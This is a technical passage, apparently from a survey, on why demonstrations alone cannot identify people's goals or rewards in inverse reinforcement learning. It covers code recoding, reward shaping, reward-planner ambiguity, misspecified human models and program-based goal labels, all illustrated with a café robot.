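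Sreeramdass and colleagues found that rewarding a code for being predictable from behaviour is not enough. They tested InfoGAIL in a simple maze where all the demonstrators went to the same place by way of different points. When they increased the weight on predictability, the new paths differed in arbitrary ways and did not reliably reach the goal, because a policy can easily reveal its code by going somewhere irrelevant.

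Their method, Guided Strategy Discovery (GSD), splits the network that recognises the demonstrators' behaviour into two parts:

$$D(s,a,z) = \sigma\big(\lambda_S[f(s,a)+g(s,a,z)]+b\big),$$

where $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, and $\lambda_S$ and $b$ adjust the scale. The function $f$ does not depend on the code. A penalty on $g^2$ keeps the code-dependent part small, so $f$ has to represent as much as possible of what is relevant for any demonstrator. Chen and colleagues had used a similar split in 2020 to separate a reward shared by all demonstrators from a small reward for each one's strategy.

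GSD then limits how much the inferred code may change between successive steps. If $\mu$ is the average code that the network infers, the constraint is

$$f(s,a)\,\|\mu(s,a)-\mu(s',a')\| \le f(s,a)\,\lambda_C\,d\,f(s',a'),$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two state-action pairs and $\lambda_C$ is a constant. When $f(s',a')$ is close to zero, a step there from a relevant state can hardly change the code. The policy therefore gains little by going somewhere irrelevant to make its code easier to recognise.

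In one experiment, a car overtook another vehicle with different gaps between them. Sreeramdass and colleagues divided the range of gaps into five intervals and trained on some of them, with five demonstrations from each. They then searched up to 50 codes for the one that produced the gap closest to a target from an interval outside the training data. GSD's error was considerably lower than the other methods'. Across all three simulated tasks, with 50 codes to search, its error was 18.3% lower than the next best method's for targets between training intervals and 24.6% lower for targets beyond them.

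GSD's assumption is reasonable for the drivers who overtake on different sides. Ideally, $f$ would cover the road to the town and both ways past the truck, while the code would represent only which side a driver chooses. The method would still need demonstrations by competent drivers, and Sreeramdass and colleagues tested it only on variation along one dimension at a time.

But in another of their experiments, an arm placed an object in different locations, and they also treated the location as a variation within one task. For a café customer who wants the cup by the sink, the location is the goal. GSD separates what the demonstrations have in common from how they differ, which may not be the same as separating the goal from the manner of achieving it. For example, if all the drivers overtook on the left but were heading for different towns, the shared part would contain their habit of overtaking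 on the left, and the code would contain their goal.

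## What demonstrations cannot reveal about goals

More recordings could add demonstrations to a cluster that has only one, but even unlimited recordings would leave some questions about the goals of the café's customers unanswered. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a stated kind determine it uniquely or up to a stated ambiguity. Demonstrations alone do not identify the numbers in a learned code, the reward that explains a policy, or the rule by which a person turns a reward into behaviour.

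### The numbers in a learned code

Suppose a learner has found a reward function $h$ and a code $z$ for each recording, and together they explain the recordings perfectly. Now take any invertible function $T$ and replace every code $z$ by $T(z)$. If a new reward function first undoes this change,

$$h'(s,a,z') = h\big(s,a,T^{-1}(z')\big),$$

every recording keeps the reward it had. The behaviour model predicts behaviour from the reward alone, so it also gives every recording the same probability as before. No number of recordings can favour one pair over the other.

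For example, let $z$ be a target position $(x,y)$ on the table, in metres. The code $(x+y,\ x-y)$ fits the demonstrations just as well. In this code, the spot (0.2, 0.6) becomes (0.8, −0.4). A customer who wants the cup further to the right and raises the first number by 0.2 will move it 10 cm to the right and 10 cm towards the back.

Requiring the entries of the code to be statistically independent does not exclude such mixtures, as Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019. Many methods for unsupervised disentanglement, which means learning without labels a code that has one meaningful factor per entry, rely on this requirement. If $x$ and $y$ are independent standard normal variables, their joint density depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees therefore gives two new independent standard normal variables. For other distributions, we can convert each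 entry to a normal variable, rotate, and convert back. So for any code with at least two independent entries, there are infinitely many other codes that mix those entries and have the same distribution.

Khemakhem and colleagues showed in 2020 that extra labels can remove most of this freedom, even if the labels do not name the factors. Suppose the café records the time of day. In the morning, the target's left–right position has a variance of 4 and its front–back position has a variance of 1. In the evening, these variances are swapped. The entries of the rotated code then have a correlation of 0.6 in the morning and −0.6 in the evening. These correlations cancel if the learner pools the recordings, but a learner that requires the entries to be independent at each time of day can reject the rotated code.

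We need more distinct times of day to rule out every recoding than to rule out rotations alone. Even when its conditions hold, the theorem leaves the order of the entries and the scale of each one undetermined. The theorem is about hidden variables that generate observed data in general. To apply it to goals, we would also have to assume that different codes always produce different recordings.

Recoding is harmless while the code stays inside the system that produced it. If one training run produces both the network that infers $z$ and the reward function or policy that uses it, the change cancels out. Recoding matters when a person has to read, set or correct the goal. It also matters when the café retrains its model, because the new model may use a different code, which would make regular customers' stored preferences meaningless. Averages also depend on the code. If one model represents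 a position along a shelf by $x$ and another by $x^3$, the average of the codes for 0 and 1 metre decodes to 0.5 metres in the first model and 0.79 in the second.

A few labelled goals are enough to determine the recoding if we know its form. For example, a linear recoding of a two-dimensional position, with a shift, has six unknown numbers, so three labelled positions that are not in a line determine it. An arbitrary recoding can vary between the labelled positions, so a finite number of labels can only approximate it, and only if it is smooth.

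### Different rewards for the same policy

Even when everybody agrees on the code, behaviour may not determine the reward it stands for. Ng, Harada and Russell described one reason in 1999. Take any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and change the reward to

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

This change, called potential shaping, leaves the optimal policies the same in every environment. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\Phi$ is 5 when a cup is over a laptop and 0 elsewhere. Moving the cup over the laptop adds 4.5 to the reward. Moving it away on the next step subtracts 5, or 4.5 after discounting. Holding it there instead subtracts 0.5 on every later step, which also adds up to 4.5 after discounting. Either way the initial gain is cancelled, so the change gives people no added incentive to hold cups over the laptop, even though it seems to.

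Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full ambiguity for demonstrators who follow the maximum causal entropy model. Rearranging that model's equations, with later rewards discounted, gives the reward in terms of the policy and the value function $V$:

$$r(s,a) = \log\pi(a\mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\mid s,a\big].$$

Unlimited demonstrations reveal the policy $\pi$ and the transition probabilities, but not the value function $V$. Cao and colleagues prove that we can replace $V$ with any function $v$ of the state, and the resulting reward will still have $\pi$ as its maximum-entropy policy, with $v$ as its value function. With 100 states and four actions, the reward has 400 entries and the policy has 300 independent numbers, which leaves the 100 values of $v$ free. Raising $v$ at one state raises the reward for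 acting there and lowers the reward for actions that lead there, so we cannot add any bonus we like to any state.

Suppose a cup is either at the sink or at the window, and at each step a customer leaves it or moves it to the other place, with equal probability. With $\gamma = 0.9$, both of these rewards explain the behaviour exactly:

| Cup's place | Action | Reward if $v = 0$ | Reward if $v = 10$ at the sink, 0 at the window |
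|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | Leave | −0.69 | 0.31 |
| Sink | Move | −0.69 | 9.31 |
| Window | Leave | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Window | Move | −0.69 | −9.69 |

The first customer is indifferent to moving the cup. The second gains reward for moving it from the sink to the window and loses that reward for moving it back. If somebody then blocks the way to the window so the cup can't move, a robot with the second customer's reward will push the cup against the obstacle forever, receiving a reward of 9.31 each time.

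### Whether people's rewards share features

Cao and colleagues do not draw the following consequence. Suppose many people act in one environment with $n$ states, and a learner wants to know whether their rewards are weighted sums of a few shared features. Each person's reward has its own free function $v$. We can split each person's log-probabilities into a part that some choice of $v$ could cancel and a part that no choice could. Let $q$ be the number of features needed for the second parts.

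Any set of rewards that explains the behaviour needs at least $q$ features, and one such set needs exactly $q$. But if $v$ varies enough from person to person, rewards that produce exactly the same behaviour can need as many as $q+n$ features. Behaviour in one environment can therefore show that a proposed set of features is too small, but it cannot confirm that people's true rewards share a small set.

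In an extreme case, the café has 100 states and every customer chooses actions at random. A reward of zero, which needs no features, explains all their choices, so $q = 0$. But the same customers could have rewards that need 100 features. A method that learns shared features will probably return a small set, because its designers limited the length of the labels. Those features will predict behaviour well until the environment changes.

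Restricting the rewards can remove the problem. If the reward in the sink example may depend only on where the cup is, leaving the cup and moving it must have the same reward, which requires $v$ to be equal at the sink and the window. Only the constant reward remains. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) give a test for when this restriction is enough and point out that the same test determines whether a second discount factor would be enough.

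### What a second environment adds

A second discount factor changes the weight of later rewards, which makes them distinguishable from immediate ones. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the indifferent customer still moves the cup half of the time, but the customer with the second reward now moves it from the sink and leaves it at the window, each with a probability of 98%. Cao and colleagues prove that two policies for the same reward, observed under different discount factors or transition probabilities, determine the reward up to a constant if the two settings differ enough.

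The condition is that no two functions $v_1$ and $v_2$, other than constants, have the same effect on the reward in both settings. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates it in terms of shaping: if non-trivial potentials match, at least two rewards explain both policies. To check the condition, Rolland and colleagues build a matrix from the two sets of transition probabilities and discount factors. They prove that the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank $2n-1$, where $n$ is the number of states. In 100 random environments with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always the required 35.

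A setting that passes the test may still be of little practical use. If the second discount factor is 0.89, the customer with the second reward moves the cup from the sink 52.5% of the time, and it takes about 1,600 observed choices to put that rate two standard errors from 50%. Cao and colleagues warn that the equations must be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the estimated policies must not cause large errors in the reward.

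Demonstrations cannot reveal some parts of a reward, however many environments they come from. Rolland and colleagues prove this for every problem with an exogenous variable, meaning one whose changes depend only on its own previous value. Suppose the café plays music that its customers cannot influence. A customer who loves jazz and one who hates it put their cups in the same places, so their behaviour does not reveal their taste. A robot that only carries cups does not need this information, but a robot that also controlled the music could not infer from their behaviour what to play.

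Identifying the reward fully is often unnecessary. In a grid world where wind pushes the agent, Rolland and colleagues could not identify the reward from any number of experts. But every reward that fitted the experts they observed under four different wind distributions also gave the right policy under a new distribution. They prove that rewards transfer in this way exactly when observing an expert in the new environment would not narrow down the reward further.

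Known features can also help identify the reward. In a model of a firm's investment decisions with 400 states, productivity varied independently of what the firm did. A second environment was not enough to identify the reward, because the matrix had a rank of 552 and 799 was needed. The reward became exactly identifiable when Rolland and colleagues assumed that it was a weighted sum of sales, capital and investment.

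### Any reward fits with a suitable planner

Those theorems assume that the observer knows how the demonstrator chooses actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour puts no limit on the reward without that knowledge. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, a function that turns any reward into a policy and contains all of the person's skills and biases. Behaviour reveals at most the policy $\pi = p(R)$. For any reward, some planner produces $\pi$ from it, such as the one that ignores its input and always returns $\pi$.

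Suppose a customer always puts the cup by the sink. Among the explanations that fit are these:

- The customer wants the cup by the sink and plans well.
- The customer wants the cup anywhere else and always chooses the worst available action.
- The customer wants nothing and puts cups by the sink regardless.

The usual way to choose among explanations that fit the demonstrations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Given any pair that fits, a short program can calculate the person's policy. A few more instructions turn that policy into an absurd pair, in which the reward is 1 for whatever action the person takes and 0 for the others, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. This pair is therefore always almost as simple as the simplest pair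 that fits. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back also takes only a few instructions, so a sensible explanation and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

They also conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to state how strong each of the person's biases is. Their evidence is that people from different cultures disagree about which behaviour is rational, and even one person's judgement varies between occasions. The measure of simplicity also depends on the programming language, and a language could be designed to make the sensible explanation the shortest. The proofs apply to languages that can briefly express operations like reversing a sign.

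Observing more environments does not necessarily help, because the reversed planner with the reversed reward acts the same as the original planner with the original reward in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people tend to want or about what counts as roughly rational. They note that people often agree about each other's motives, so people must share some of these assumptions. The experiment by Shah and colleagues fits this conclusion, since their method could learn a planner and rewards together only when it started from an optimal planner.

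The observer may not know what the demonstrator believes either. A customer who reaches towards an empty shelf may want a cup and believe that one is there. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, treat the goal and the believed environment as a single unknown. They prove that every system, however simple, behaves optimally for at least one combination of the two, though that combination may be trivial. There are usually several. They count this as a strength of their theory because they see attributing goals as the observer's choice. If a robot has to act on the attribution, its designers must add this choice to their assumptions.

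### Wrong assumptions about the demonstrator

Designers assume a model of how the demonstrator behaves, and that model is never exactly right. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) study which errors in the model are harmless. They consider a learner with unlimited data that assumes one model while the demonstrator follows another. An error is harmless if the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true reward or, under a stricter test, if it ranks all policies in the same order.

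| Assumed model | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann: probability grows exponentially with the optimal Q-value | Any, if the most likely actions are exactly the optimal ones | Only the degree of randomness |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | Only the weight on entropy |

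The Boltzmann model is therefore fairly robust to odd mistakes, as long as people choose the best action most often. None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate find the result for the discount factor surprising, because researchers often choose that factor somewhat arbitrarily.

For example, a customer can take a plain mug now, for a reward of 1, or walk two steps further to a favourite mug, for a reward of 3. If the customer's discount factor is 0.5, the favourite mug is worth 0.75 now, so the customer takes the plain one. A learner that assumes optimal behaviour and a discount factor of 0.9 infers that the reward for the favourite mug is at most 1/0.81 ≈ 1.23. A robot that plans with this inferred reward and a factor of 0.9 brings the plain mug, although it would fetch the favourite one if it had the true reward.

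*Human irrationality* (2021) reports that, in simulations with biased agents, wrongly assuming Boltzmann behaviour made inference far worse. Getting the type of bias right was often enough. For example, a learner that knew an agent was short-sighted, but not how short-sighted, usually did much better than one that assumed the Boltzmann model.

#### Small errors

Skalse and Abate's test requires exactly the same optimal policies. They expected that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct result, but left the question open. However, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) later showed that, for a very wide class of behaviour models, arbitrarily small errors in the observed policy, the discount factor or the dynamics remove any guarantee that the inferred reward is accurate.

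Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, but they begin with a similar warning. They consider continuous actions and a learner that chooses the reward under which the recorded actions are most likely. They prove that, for any dataset and any assumed model of the demonstrator, a demonstrator can differ from the model by an arbitrarily small amount and still cause a very large error in the inferred reward.

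The proof changes the demonstrator's behaviour only at the exact actions in the dataset. For example, a spike in the probability density that is 100 units high and a millionth of a unit wide contains a probability of only 0.0001. It hardly changes what the demonstrator does, but it can make the density at the recorded action a hundred times as high. If the true demonstrator has such spikes only under the true reward, a learner whose model of the demonstrator leaves them out can infer a very different reward. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the spikes would have to match a dataset that nobody has seen in advance.

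They then prove a positive result under an extra condition, strong log-concavity. It roughly means that an action that becomes less likely as a reward parameter rises does not become more likely again as the parameter rises further. If the condition holds with a constant $c$, the expected squared error in the reward parameters $\theta$ is at most

$$\frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big],$$

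where $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator's policy, $\tilde\pi$ is the assumed one, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much they differ. Halving the divergence halves the bound.

The bound can be too loose to be useful. Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that a wrong discount factor causes. With four actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, their formula gives a bound of 7.3. For $c = 1$, the squared error is then at most 14.5, which is uninformative for a parameter between 0 and 1.

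Their experiments are more informative. In one, ten people played a spacecraft-landing game, and the learner had to infer where the landing pad was. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues fitted a policy to the recordings and treated it as the true human policy. They then moved the assumed model in steps from near-optimal play towards this policy, and the error in the inferred position shrank as the model got closer to it. The test covers only models between near-optimal play and the fitted policy, so it does not show what happens when designers improve a model in the wrong respect.

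The two lines of work disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Hong and colleagues assume that the reward is identifiable, and in their experiments it had only one unknown number. The more pessimistic results allow almost any reward, so a small error in the model can combine with all the freedom in the choice of reward described above. Skalse and Abate note that their negative results may not hold when the set of rewards is restricted. For instance, if exactly one transition has a reward, the discount factor does not affect which policies are optimal, so assuming the wrong one does no harm. A learner that knows each customer wants a cup in one particular place is close to this case, unlike the learner with the two mugs, which has to weigh one reward against another.

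### Demonstrators with a consistent bias

If the possible goals are known, a learner can also learn the behaviour model from examples instead of assuming one. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) trains a separate imitation policy for each goal on demonstrations labelled with that goal. For a new demonstration, it selects the goal whose policy most closely matches the observed actions.

In one example, a person leaves home for either a grocery shop to the north-east or a workplace to the south-east. The person likes to walk through a park in the north, so they reach the shop by going north first and then east. If they set off east, a method that assumes optimal behaviour cannot distinguish the two goals, because a shortest route to either can start that way. A method trained on the person's earlier walks infers the workplace, because the person usually starts north when going to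 the shop.

In the corresponding experiment, an agent on a 9 × 9 grid had two possible goals and the same kind of preference between equally short routes. Given the first 20% to 40% of a path, all three versions of the method identified the goal perfectly in ten runs, scoring 1 on F1, a measure that combines false positives and missed cases. A method that learned optimal Q-values for each goal scored between about 0.3 and 0.5, no better than guessing. The demonstrators were programs with a built-in bias, so the result shows how a consistent bias can affect goal recognition, but not how often people have one this strong.

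The advantage depended on how the agents behaved. In another test, agents made unnecessary turns before every action, and the methods received 30% of each path. With six possible goals, a version based on behaviour cloning scored 0.84 and the Q-value method scored 0.57. When the agents took the shortest path without extra turns, behaviour cloning scored 0.79 and the Q-value method scored 0.87. An accurate assumption helps when there are only a few demonstrations, and here there were seven per goal.

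Elhadad and colleagues do not have to decide whether the park is a bias or part of what the person wants, because their policies predict the walk either way. A robot planning a new route for this person would have to decide, but it could not do so from the recordings alone, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann give. Elhadad and colleagues' method also needs a fixed list of goals and an environment that does not change.

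### Equivalent rewards, new environments and labels

Skalse and Abate distinguish between using IRL to imitate somebody and using it to learn what the person really wants. A common reply to all these results is that an equivalent reward is good enough, and this is true of potential shaping when the aim is imitation in the same environment. A robot that optimises a shaped reward behaves as well as one with the original reward, from any starting state. If the transition probabilities or the discount factor change, none of the three standard models can guarantee this, even when the model was correct.

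The reply does not work for the ambiguity between rewards and planners, because the robot optimises the inferred reward with its own planner, not the person's. If the learner infers that the customer with the cup by the sink is choosing the worst actions for a reversed reward, the robot will take the cup anywhere but the sink. If it instead infers a reward of 1 for whatever the person does, the robot will copy the person exactly, including the mistakes IRL was supposed to remove.

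Collecting demonstrations in several environments resolves the ambiguity caused by reward shaping, provided that the behaviour model is right and the environments differ enough. Rolland and colleagues suggest that one person whose surroundings change over time could supply these demonstrations. But this also requires knowing that the reward stayed the same. The café's recordings have no goal labels, so nobody can tell whether Monday's and Tuesday's customers wanted the same thing. Recording who made each request would help with regular customers whose tastes are stable, but not with a person who wants the cup in a different place every day.

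Labels help the most. Labelled goals determine the code, and tasks with known rewards let a learner find out how people behave, or predict the reward from behaviour without a behaviour model. But labels still require an assumption about people, because somebody has to supply them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's reports of their own values change with the order of the questions. It is safe to assume that a customer can point out where a cup should go, but the same customer may change their answer from one week to the next when asked whether the walk through the park is a pleasure or a habit.

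## Tasks whose goals do not fit a fixed set of coordinates

Suppose the café robot uses a target position as its label $z$ and has the reward formula for every position. The café's customers then start to add conditions.

One customer asks the robot not to spill. If everyone minds spills equally, the designers can add a spill penalty to the shared function $h$ and leave $z$ unchanged, provided that the state includes how full the cup is and how far it tilts. But if some customers would accept a few spilled drops for faster service, two people with the same target can have different rewards, so $z$ needs a weight for spilling, which most designers would have thought of.

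Another customer wants the cup kept away from a laptop. This also requires a weight, but $z$ now needs a weight for every object that somebody may want to protect, and few designers would include one for a wet watercolour. A weight also discourages a route without forbidding it. With the earlier penalties of 5 for passing over the laptop and 1 per step, the robot would cross the laptop to avoid a detour of 13 steps or more. Side constraints like these change the route but not the target, so a designer who checks only where the cups end up will not notice if a constraint is missing.

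A customer with a dirty cup wants it washed before it goes on the tray, so the reward depends on what happened earlier. Adding the steps and their order to $z$ is not enough, because for a given $z$, $h(s,a,z)$ depends only on the current state and action. The state must also record whether anyone has washed the cup. Designers can add this record if they know in advance that washing will matter. The customer's goal of a clean cup on the tray stays the same throughout the demonstration, unlike that of a person who switches goals partway through.

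Another person wants the cup wherever their guest will sit. If the guest sits by the window on Monday, that position as a goal label determines Monday's reward exactly, but the label is wrong on Tuesday, when the guest sits by the door. To work on both days, $z$ has to be a rule that maps the room to a position. Designers could list a few such rules, but they would have to add an entry for each new one, such as "the seat nearest the heater".

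Finally, the owner asks the robot to tidy the kitchen. Specifying a position for each object takes 15 numbers for five objects and 33 for eleven, so no fixed length works. Exact positions are also too specific, because a cup may go anywhere in the cupboard. The label has to be a set of conditions that grows with the number of objects, and nobody can list beforehand everything people mean by "tidy".

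Any fixed list of possible goals may leave out what a person wants. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) describe a person who pushes a robot's arm to make it carry cups closer to the table, but the robot's model of what people care about does not include distance from the table. They point out that even a more complex model is not guaranteed to include every possibility.

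### A confident answer from too small a list

A learner can be certain of its answer even when its list of possible goals is too short. Suppose the robot's list contains the sink, the window and the tray. Every step has a reward of −1, and the recording ends when the customer being recorded puts the cup down in its final place. The customer carries a dirty cup to the tap, washes it and takes it to the tray, for a total reward of −7. Going straight to the tray would have given −3.

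The recording ends at the tray, so the tray has a probability of 100% and the other two goals have a probability of zero. The goal label gives the right place but omits the washing, so the robot will carry the next dirty cup straight to the tray.

If there are only these two routes, a maximum-entropy demonstrator who just wanted the cup on the tray would take the longer one with probability $1/(1+e^4)$, or 1.8%. This low likelihood is a warning that none of the hypotheses may be correct, but the warning is lost when Bayes' rule rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Bobu and colleagues make the same criticism of methods that keep track of uncertainty, because these methods estimate which hypothesis is correct without checking whether any of them is.

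### Programs as goals

A label can be a program instead of a list of numbers. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, it is a short Python program that takes a description of the scene and returns a specification for a robot planner. The description lists the objects, their shapes and positions, and relations such as one object being on another. A specification can require the robot to achieve some conditions, complete several specifications in order, or keep a condition true while completing another specification.

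Most of the café's requests have a natural translation:

| Request | Program |
|---|---|
| Do not spill | Achieve "cup by the sink" while keeping the cup upright |
| Wash the cup first | Achieve "cup in the sink", then "cup on the tray" |
| Put it where the guest will sit | Find the guest's seat in the scene, then achieve "cup at that seat" |
| Tidy the kitchen | Go through all the objects and add a condition for each |

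The planner can turn any valid specification into movements, so it provides the policy factorisation, and the program is $z$. The program can have any length and adapts to a new scene by looking up the objects there.

However, the designers still choose the vocabulary. The published system can pick up, move and place objects. Its conditions include "in", "on", "holding" and constraints on an object's pose, such as being upright. It could put a cup in the sink but not wash it. To keep away from a laptop, it would need a new condition that it could check with its cameras.

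#### How the planner scores a program

The method scores a program by how likely a person with that intent would have been to give the demonstration. It assumes that people first choose a strategy, such as which objects to move in which order, and then the exact movements. For each strategy, the planner samples $N$ ways to carry it out, with costs $c_j$, and calculates

$$F = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\Big[\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N e^{-\beta c_j}\,\mathbf 1_j\Big],$$

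where $\mathbf 1_j$ is 1 if the attempt works and 0 otherwise, and $\beta$ sets how strongly people prefer cheaper movements. The probability of a strategy is proportional to $e^{-\beta' F}$, where $\beta'$ plays the same role for strategies.

This favours strategies that are hard to get wrong. Suppose we sample ten ways of lifting a cup onto a tray and ten ways of sliding it there. All ten lifts work, each at a cost of 2, but only one slide works, at a cost of 1. With $\beta=\beta'=1$, $F$ is 2 for lifting and 3.3 for sliding, so people lift the cup 79% of the time, even though the best slide has a lower cost.

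The planner also searches for strategies the demonstrator could have used but did not. A trip to the tap is evidence for washing only because the customer could have gone straight to the tray. If the tap were on the way, the trip would be much weaker evidence.

The score also has to favor specific programs. Suppose that one in four efficient ways of putting down a mug leaves it on the coaster, and one in 20 of those also keeps it upright throughout. A movement that does both is then 80 times as likely under a program that requires both as under one that only requires putting the mug down. The method estimates this factor one condition at a time. A planner with the "upright" constraint keeps the mug upright in every sample, so its samples cannot be used to estimate how rarely the mug stays upright without that constraint.

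The same reasoning made "by the sink, handle left" more probable than "by the sink" in the earlier example, so it can add conditions that nobody cared about. A prior has to counteract this. Here the prior comes mainly from a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and suggests programs that people might plausibly have in mind. An optional penalty for long programs can also help.

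There are infinitely many programs, so the vision-language model writes a small set of candidates and the planner scores them. The model then receives the scores and details of what failed, and revises the weaker programs, repeating this for several rounds. The paper acknowledges that the result is not a true sample from the posterior. The scores also compare only the programs the model has suggested, so if the right program is not among them, the method can again be confidently wrong.

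#### Results

One set of tests used 35 tasks in which an agent slides shapes around a two-dimensional tabletop. For example, it may have to put the largest triangle at the top right and then the other triangles at the bottom left. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* compares the full method with a version in which the vision-language model refines its own programs without the planner's scores. The results table shows how often each version produced the right behaviour in new scenes.

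| Tasks | Demonstrations | With planner's scores | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1 | 30.4% | 18.7% |
| Spatial | 3 | 58.9% | 22.4% |
| Spatial, with counting or conditions | 3 | 24.0% | 14.5% |

People who watched the same demonstrations also made many mistakes. The method identified the intent more often from three demonstrations than people did from one.

The other tests used a real robot arm and four long sorting and tidying tasks. In scenes with new objects, layouts and clutter, the planned behaviour was right 42% of the time after one demonstration and 57% after three. Without the planner's scores, the success rate after three demonstrations fell to 10%. The method found the right program for three of the four tasks with either one or three demonstrations. Many of the remaining failures came from scenes that were hard to plan in.

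These percentages measure planned behaviour in reconstructed scenes, not completed tasks. When the arm carried out the plans, it sometimes missed or dropped objects. Four tasks are also too few to show how often the system's vocabulary can express what people intend.

### Proposing goals and filtering them

People also seem to think of a few plausible goals and then reject those that do not fit. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) models this with the block-stacking game that Ramírez and Geffner used, in which an observer watches someone stack lettered blocks and guesses the word being spelled. Ramírez and Geffner supplied 20 possible words, but here the word can be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks can spell, which gives between 145 and 807 possibilities depending on the blocks.

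After every action, the algorithm does the following:

1. Propose $N$ words that would complete part of a word already on the table, using statistics about which letters follow each other.
2. Simulate how a person would plan to build each proposed word, and weight the word by its prior probability and by how well the plans explain all the actions so far. Divide this weight by the probability of proposing the word.
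3. Multiply the weight of each older candidate by the probability of the latest action.
4. Draw $N$ candidates according to their weights and merge duplicates.

Dividing by the proposal probability keeps a word from seeming more probable just because the algorithm proposes it more often. Suppose two words are equally probable, but the algorithm proposes one 80% of the time and the other 20%. In ten proposals, the first word appears eight times on average, with a relative weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 each time, and the second appears twice, with a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, so each word's total weight is 10.

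When a player has stacked "ink", the algorithm may propose "pink". If the player then puts the "t" on top of the "p", "pink" becomes unlikely, because the player would have to remove the "t" first. An algorithm that used only letter statistics would keep proposing "pink".

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the model's guesses with those of 100 people in 16 games. Each person played eight games, typing and deleting guesses as the tower grew, and earned more for a correct answer if their list of guesses was shorter. The researchers measured the overlap between the distributions of people's guesses and the model's, where 1 means the distributions are identical. The model scored between 0.33 and 0.36, and scored highest when it kept only two candidates. Exact inference over every possible word scored 0.31, and proposals without planning scored between 0.30 and 0.32. Two random halves of the participants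 scored 0.44 against each other.

These differences are small, and the researchers chose the model's settings to fit people's guesses. They also excluded 175 of the 800 game responses because participants had not updated their guesses or had only added to them. The games in which an obvious completion stopped making sense are better evidence. In those games, both people and the full model were considerably more accurate than proposals without planning, which suggests that people consider how a player would plan.

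The method makes a huge list of goals manageable, but it still needs the list. Every candidate is a word from a dictionary, and its reward is known because the goal is always to build a tower that spells the word. In a café, a proposal system could suggest "make tea" when somebody boils a kettle, but it would still need a reward or a planner for making tea.

### Turning every reward into a goal

If every task consisted of reaching some state, a goal state would always be enough to label the task. In *Learning to Maximize Rewards via Reaching Goals*, a post on the blog of the ICLR machine-learning conference, Zheng, Bastankhah and colleagues (2026) prove that any reward-maximisation problem can be converted into a goal-reaching problem.

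They first rescale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1. They then add two states to the environment, "success" and "failure", which the agent can never leave. After action $a$ in state $s$, the new transition probabilities are

$$\begin{aligned}
p'(s'\mid s,a) &= \gamma\,p(s'\mid s,a) \quad\text{for each original state } s',\\
p'(\text{success}\mid s,a) &= (1-\gamma)\,r(s,a),\\
p'(\text{failure}\mid s,a) &= (1-\gamma)\,(1-r(s,a)).
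\end{aligned}$$

So with probability $\gamma$ the task continues as before, and otherwise it ends in a lottery in which the reward is the chance of success. The probability that it continues for $t$ steps is $\gamma^t$, which gives

$$P(\text{success}) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

This is the expected return times a constant, so the policy most likely to reach "success" is also the best policy for the original reward.

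Consider again the two customers who disagreed about carrying a cup over a laptop. If we rescale each customer's rewards so that the worst step is 0 and the best is 1, the chances of success are:

| Customer's weights | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| (−5, −1) | 88.0% | 93.2% |
| (−0.5, −1) | 78.9% | 72.7% |

The preferences are the same as before, but both customers now have the same goal, the "success" state, so the label no longer distinguishes them. The transition probabilities now distinguish them, and these contain the customers' rewards, so constructing a customer's environment requires knowing that customer's reward.

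For intent inference, the conversion therefore only moves the labelling problem from the rewards to the dynamics. The tasks now share a goal, but they no longer share their dynamics. We could put each customer's weights into the state to make the dynamics the same again, but we would then have to infer the weights. A demonstration does not directly help either, because "success" exists only in the converted problem and never appears in a recording.

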